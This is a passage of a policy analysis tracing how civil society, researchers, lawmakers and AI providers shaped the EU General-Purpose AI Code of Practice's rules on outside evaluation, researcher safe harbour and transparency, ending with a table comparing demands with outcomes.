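Their more original argument was that outside evaluation would help European businesses. A car manufacturer can demand certificates from its suppliers, but a start-up that builds on a large American model usually has to accept the terms it is offered. If nobody independent has tested the model, the start-up must either carry the legal and reputational risk or pay for tests itself. One outside evaluation could serve thousands of such customers, but only if they learn the results, and the final Code provides for very little disclosure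 to them.

The call was extended from two weeks to four, the search period Soder and Oueslati had requested. They published on 20 March, while the chairs were still collecting comments, so they may have influenced the change. But no public document attributes it to them, and the drafters may have reused a convenient figure, since the Code also uses 20 business days for the length of evaluations. The default itself was already in the March draft when Soder and Oueslati published.

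No specialist evaluator, such as METR or Apollo Research, appears to have published its own submission on the drafts, though evaluators may have commented privately through the survey or the working groups. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether evaluators asked for more time, deeper access or better legal protection, or whether they worried about being unable to meet demand.

### What the companies objected to

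The most detailed public statement of the providers' position is *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an unsigned submission in the German lobby register. It argues that outside assessment should be encouraged but not required, both before and after release. Its argument is based on Recital 114, the immaturity of evaluation science and the small number of expert assessors.

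The recital supports the claim that the Act itself leaves a choice between internal and external testing. A voluntary code can still require more, since a provider can refuse to sign. But the companies had some reason for concern, because the AI Office was likely to judge non-signatories partly by comparison with the Code.

The submission proposed encouraging outside assessment only if three conditions were all met: the model posed additional risks, the provider lacked the expertise to assess them, and it could find a qualified assessor. In the December draft, either additional risk or a lack of expertise had been enough to trigger the commitment. Under the proposal, a large company with its own biologists and hackers would hardly ever even have been encouraged to seek outside assessment. But the main reason for using an outside assessor is that even a highly competent company can have an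 interest in a good result.

The same document opposed the draft's emphasis on white-box and grey-box access and its detailed qualifications for evaluators, such as a PhD. It suggested bug bounties and outside contributions to internal tests instead. It also proposed moving harmful manipulation off the compulsory list, on the grounds that manipulation depends heavily on the product around the model. The objection to the qualifications has some merit, since a fixed profile could exclude capable people with unusual careers. The final Code treats the credentials as indicative, provides for access to a model's internals only "as appropriate", and keeps manipulation on the compulsory list.

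Trade associations mostly complained about the overall burden. Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden* reported an open letter in which twelve of them called the third draft encouraging "but still insufficient" and its reporting obligations too cumbersome. When the final text appeared, CCIA Europe (2025) still considered the safety measures "overly prescriptive and disproportionate", and gave external evaluations as its example.

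The Ada Lovelace Institute had argued that testing, monitoring and transparency cost a small fraction of what a company spends on computing to train such a model. If so, cost was a weak objection for the largest providers. The shortage of qualified evaluators was a stronger objection, because even a rich company can't immediately increase the supply. The exemption for providers that look for qualified evaluators and fail to find any addresses that problem without making outside testing optional for everyone.

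### The Parliament's negotiators and the argument about access

On 25 March 2025, eight people who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to Virkkunen. They included Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators, and Carme Artigas, who had represented the Spanish presidency of the Council. They objected that assessing many risks to rights and democracy had become voluntary in the draft Code, and said this was never the intention of the agreement. Fortune (2025) quoted their warning about AI providers that "adopt more extreme political positions", and reported Benifei's view that the Trump administration's hostility to European technology rules might have contributed to the weaker draft.

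The letter was significant evidence of what the negotiators had wanted, and the civil society groups cited it. But it concerned the list of risks and contained no request about outside evaluators.

Campaigners also objected to how the Commission ran the process. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, concluded that large technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" (Euronews, 2025). Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* linked the debate over responsibility for assessment to the industry's long-standing aim of shifting that responsibility to the companies that build products on the models. In June, Nemitz and Oueslati's *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025) accused the Commission of giving a few leading US companies privileged access as the drafting neared its end.

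The drafts confirm part of this. The chairs held dedicated workshops for providers from the first round, and in March they were still planning additional ones for civil society. Meeting providers separately made practical sense, because they would have to carry out the measures and knew how their testing worked. Still, the extra meetings gave companies more chances to explain why a sentence was unworkable than campaigners had to answer.

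The last dispute was over whether providers should publish their safety frameworks and reports. Under the November draft they would have done so, with redactions for security and for commercial information whose disclosure would cause harm "disproportionate to the societal benefit". By early July, the Commission had presented a version without the public transparency provisions. On 4 July, authors' and civil society groups published an open letter asking for them to be restored, according to the European Writers' Council's *Code of Practice* (2025). MLex's *Civil society, academics ask to enhance transparency in EU code* (2025) summarised their argument that publishing the risk-management documents was fully in line with the Act.

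The final Code came out six days later with only the limited duty to publish summaries. Some members of the Parliament, including Benifei and Axel Voss, alleged last-minute removals. Andrews reports in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that they asked why the Parliament had not been consulted when most providers had "reportedly" received the full final draft. The members did not claim to know first-hand that providers had received it.

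### The campaign for a safe harbour

The demand for a safe harbour predated the Code. In March 2024, a group of AI researchers led by Shayne Longpre proposed that companies give good-faith safety research a "legal and technical safe harbor", meant to protect researchers from lawsuits and account closures. Hundreds of people signed an open letter in support.

The Code's wording closely resembles that of Longpre's proposal. The March 2025 draft promised a "legal and technical safe harbour regime", and the final clause still pairs "legal" with "technical". One of Longpre's co-authors, Rishi Bommasani, was a vice-chair of the drafting group on transparency and copyright. However, a different group, under Marietje Schaake, handled the governance part of the draft, where the safe harbour began. Someone involved probably knew the proposal, given the shared phrase, but no public document shows who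 introduced it or why.

The chairs gave a more ordinary explanation for the first big step, turning November's open question into December's safe harbour. They noted that "few respondents objected" to the measure on testing after release, and said they wanted to outline what a safe harbour might involve. CAIDP had asked for one in its comments on the November draft, but the chairs didn't mention any particular request.

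Their summary of the next round records objections to "non-restrictive access" and to paperwork, but none to the promise of non-retaliation itself, which may be why the promise survived. A provider loses little by promising not to sue careful researchers, but giving many people free access to a model without safeguards costs money and creates risks.

The campaign got less than it wanted. The final clause probably doesn't cover researchers whom the provider never admitted, including many the campaign had hoped to protect. After the Code was published, Partnership on AI asked for future versions to include "robust safe harbor provisions for evaluators" covering testing before and after release.

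### Where the two camps agreed and differed

Rights groups and safety groups signed letters together at least twice. The Future Society and Pour Demain, which work on AI governance, signed both the spring letter about rights and children and the July letter about transparency. So did the European Writers' Council and the Centre for AI and Digital Humanism. 5Rights and ARTICLE 19 signed the spring letter, and the safety organisations SaferAI and CeSIA signed the July letter. The Future of Life Institute was not among the spring signatories or the first signatories in July.

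Rights groups and safety groups both wanted companies to have less freedom to decide what others could check. The rights groups wanted the compulsory list to include more harms, while the safety groups wanted a firmer duty to bring in outside evaluators for whatever was on it. These demands were complementary, because the public would learn nothing about discrimination from outside tests if it was not on the list, and a longer list would do little for independence if companies did all the testing themselves.

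CAIDP wanted evaluators to be free of conflicts of interest above all. Soder and Oueslati wanted the AI Office to accredit evaluators that providers would trust with their information, and Partnership on AI emphasised a broad range of expertise. Independence and trust can conflict, since the evaluator a company trusts most may be the one it has worked with for years.

The July letter united groups from both camps in calling for risk reports to be published. Soder and Oueslati were more cautious, and wanted evaluators to protect commercially sensitive details so that companies would cooperate. These aims are compatible, but somebody has to decide what to publish and what to keep confidential, and neither document proposes who.

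In their documents, the campaigners also don't explain how an evaluator paid by a provider should stay independent, or how to publish a finding that could help someone build a weapon. They don't ask for testing teams to include specialists in discrimination or child safety, although the spring letter's demands would have created work for such people.

### When the Code might change

No date for revising the Code appears to have been set by early December 2026. The third draft provided for regular review by the AI Office and the AI Board, and the chairs attached recommendations for updating it, including in emergencies. The Ada Lovelace Institute welcomed these because it saw the draft mainly as a record of existing company practice that later versions could improve on.

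A revision would not automatically bind today's Signatories. The Code is voluntary, and the March draft expressly preserved the need for them to sign any update. If the AI Office proposed a much stricter rule on outside testing, some companies might stay with the old text or leave the Code. WITNESS supported updating the three chapters separately, which would at least prevent a copyright dispute from delaying a change to the rules on evaluators.

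For now, the AI Office can change practice through guidance, as it has begun to do on evaluators' independence and qualifications. Guidance is quicker than redrafting the Code, but it can only interpret existing commitments. It could explain how early a search for evaluators must start, for example, but could hardly add discrimination to the compulsory list.

### Demands and outcomes

The last column shows whether there is any evidence of influence besides a match between a request and the Code's text. The chairs' explanations are the best evidence available, but they cover only the changes made up to March 2025.

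| Demand | Who made it | Final Code | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing by default | Soder and Oueslati; Future of Life Institute | Largely met, with two exemptions | Match only; the default was back in the March draft |
| Exemption only after a four-week search | Soder and Oueslati | Partly met: 20 business days as an example, but similarly safe models are also exempt | Match only |
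| Outside testing as an option | Unsigned submission for providers | Not met | Company objections did narrow the December draft, according to the chairs |
| Evaluators who protect trade secrets | Some participants | Met | The chairs gave this as their reason in March |
| More time for the evaluation industry | Some participants | Delayed start in the March draft, dropped in July | The chairs gave this as their reason in March |
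| Accredited evaluators without conflicts of interest | CAIDP; Soder and Oueslati on accreditation | Partly met: independence, but no accreditation | None |
| Rights and child-safety risks on the compulsory list | *Civil society’s urgent warning*; CAIDP | Partly met: providers must consider them | Benifei said the negotiators had secured provisions on rights |
| Manipulation off the compulsory list | Unsigned submission for providers | Not met | None |
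| Safe harbour for researchers | Longpre and other researchers; CAIDP | Partly met: non-retaliation under five conditions | Shared wording; the chairs credited nobody |
| Limits on researchers' access | Some participants | Met: stricter criteria allowed for sensitive versions | The chairs gave this as their reason in March |
| Public risk-management documents | July open letter; members of the Parliament | Mostly not met: summaries, and only where necessary | None |
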